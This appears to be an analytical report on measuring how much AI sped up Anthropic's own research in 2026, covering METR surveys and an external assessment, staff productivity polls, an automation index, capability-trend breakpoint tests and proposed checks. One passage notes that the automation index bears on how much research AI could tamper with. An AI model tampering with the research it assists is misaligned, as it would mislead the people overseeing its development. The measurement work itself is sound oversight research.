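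Surveys can ask about value directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for research, though people find it harder to judge.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

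People in that trial overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points on average. The same correction may not apply to other surveys, because METR knows of no other study that has collected both self-reports and measured times from the same people, and the trial's 16 developers used AI tools that are now far out of date. Nobody knows what gain a trial would measure for an employee who reports a tenfold gain today.

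In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier and three times the 4x in the April system card. METR regarded these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

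### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude.

The index tracks how much work has passed from people to AI. That bears on how much of the research AI could tamper with, but it doesn't give the labor speedup. If the 26% were work that people used to do, and it now took them no time, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast (own calculation). AI's help with the other 74% would add to that. But the gain from the 26% could be close to nothing if much of it is work nobody would otherwise have done. The index also doesn't measure how fast the resulting models improve.

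### Looking for a bend in the capability trend

Anthropic introduced a test to measure progress itself in its April system card for Mythos Preview. The test first combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score. For this, Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

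The method, item response theory, places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and the method estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Anthropic can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests. The ability estimate is less certain for a model that took few tests, or few that were hard enough.

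Anthropic plots these scores over time, including only models that set a new company record. It picks one of these models as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

The test gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview, depending on the breakpoint. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The line fitted after the Opus 4.6 break covers only the two months before Mythos Preview, so it depends almost entirely on one model. If the same model had come out a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3 (own calculation).

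Mythos Preview's score was uncertain too, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

Waiting for more models doesn't always help. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was about one point above the old trend line, compared with almost six for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 set no record, so it didn't count in the test, and neither did Claude Opus 4.8 in May. The next frontier model arrived in June.

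Even a well-measured bend wouldn't show what caused it, because more staff, more chips or a lucky discovery would also bend the line. Anthropic attributed the April bend to its human researchers but withheld the details.

Anthropic therefore uses the test mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if the line hasn't bent, AI can't have sped up progress much. But the line would also stay straight if AI were only offsetting a slowdown, and Anthropic's September remark about maintaining its pace suggests this may have happened.

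### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how much progress sped up and why. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks close to twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

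That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account that human advances produced the bend at Mythos Preview.

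On METR's central figures, AI had not quite doubled the pace of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. With Greenblatt's constants, that factor requires a labor speedup of about 3.2, compared with 5 if AI had caused the whole rise. With the same 80% share, METR's full range corresponds to labor speedups from about 1.7 to 6 (own calculations).

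Kwa's 2.83 for the spring is well within that range, and Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55 is slightly below it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold.

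Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Labor and capability in 2026

The measures of labor and of capability moved very differently.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
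|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code per Anthropic contributor, against 2021–2024 | 2.5x (late 2025) | 8x (second quarter of 2026) | 3.2-fold |
| Gain reported by Anthropic's staff | 4x (spring) | 12x (October) | 3-fold |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Over 26-fold |
| Growth of the frontier on Epoch AI's index, in points a year | 14 (since late 2024) | 16.4 (since August 2025, OpenAI's estimate) | Up by about a sixth |
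| Growth of Anthropic's own index, including unreleased models | 1 (before October 2025) | 1.9 (since then) | 1.9-fold |

Labor measures roughly tripled or more while the wider frontier stayed close to its old slope, mostly because a large gain in labor converts into a much smaller gain in overall progress. Under Kwa's formula and Greenblatt's constants, the rise in code output from 2.5x to 8x should have made overall progress about 27% faster, or about 15% faster with equal shares of labor and compute and a σ of 0.5 between them (own calculations). METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 came from a full year of data on one company, so a change of 15% or 27% within half a year would be almost impossible to detect.

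The delay between research and release also hides some of the effect, because a model released in September partly reflects research done in the spring. The unreleased models make it hard to maintain that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, though thezvi concedes that the released models alone could be read that way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The last of these finished training in September or October. Epoch's public index can't include unreleased models, so it will tend to show an acceleration late.

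A weaker explanation is that the index has too few hard benchmarks to detect a gain at the frontier. METR also warned of errors in the other direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, that AI improves rapidly at narrow optimization tasks but much less at broader work. A benchmark index could then rise quickly even if progress elsewhere were slow.

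Compute limits and inflated labor measures are much harder to tell apart. Suppose Anthropic's staff were 12 times as fast in October. Under Greenblatt's constants, overall progress would be nearly three times as fast. With a σ of 0.5, it would be about 1.6 times as fast, which matches the AI contribution implied by METR's central figures. A labor speedup of 3.2 with Greenblatt's milder compute limit also gives 1.6 (own calculations). An overall speedup of 1.6 could therefore mean that the polls are nearly right and compute is very scarce, or that the polls are about four times too high and compute is much less of a constraint.

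The trials and surveys make the second possibility more likely, as does METR's finding of no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during its work, and it has little confidence in that finding.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A new data center would help the company tell whether compute is scarce or the polls overstate the labor speedup. If labor had sped up 12-fold and σ were 0.5, doubling the compute for experiments would make algorithmic progress about 86% faster. If labor had sped up 3.2-fold under Greenblatt's constants, the same doubling would make it only about 37% faster (own calculations). If compute were scarce, the company would also notice before the data center opened that researchers had prepared far more promising experiments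 than the chips could run.

Taking AI away would test the polls more directly. METR suggests asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up their AI tools for a month, then removing the tools from some of them at random. METR proposed this to get more honest answers, but inside a company it would also show how much research people finish without AI. Unlike a trial of single tasks, a month gives people time to return to choosing tasks as they would without AI. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of a colleague's work better than the colleague does.

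A company could test for delay by dating each model by when its training finished and comparing its score with the labor measures from several months earlier. If the sharp rise in code output in early 2026 sped up research, the scores of models that finish training in late 2026 should continue to move further above the old trend. If the scores return to that trend, the extra code probably did little to speed up research.

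The best check on the index is for a company to retrain a model to a fixed level of ability and record how much computation it takes, since this doesn't need ever harder benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year (own calculation). This kind of figure misses improvements that help only large models, so the company would need to repeat the exercise at several sizes. The paper asks companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending between people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could publish all three without revealing the advances themselves.

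### How early the warnings came

By Kwa's formula, a labor speedup of 2 requires four times the old code output. Anthropic's output per person passed that level in late 2025 or early 2026. The capability test first showed a bend in April 2026, but Anthropic had good reason to attribute it to human researchers. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its summer system cards. By late September, it put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. METR's estimate of the pace and of AI's share in it came on November 5.

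The code count would have given a warning at least seven months before anyone outside Anthropic could confirm that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. But on Rush's figures, the labor speedup was still only 1.6 in the second quarter of 2026, so a company that accepted his discount would have had no warning to act on. METR's confirmation left even less time to act, because Anthropic announced five days later that it had met its threshold.
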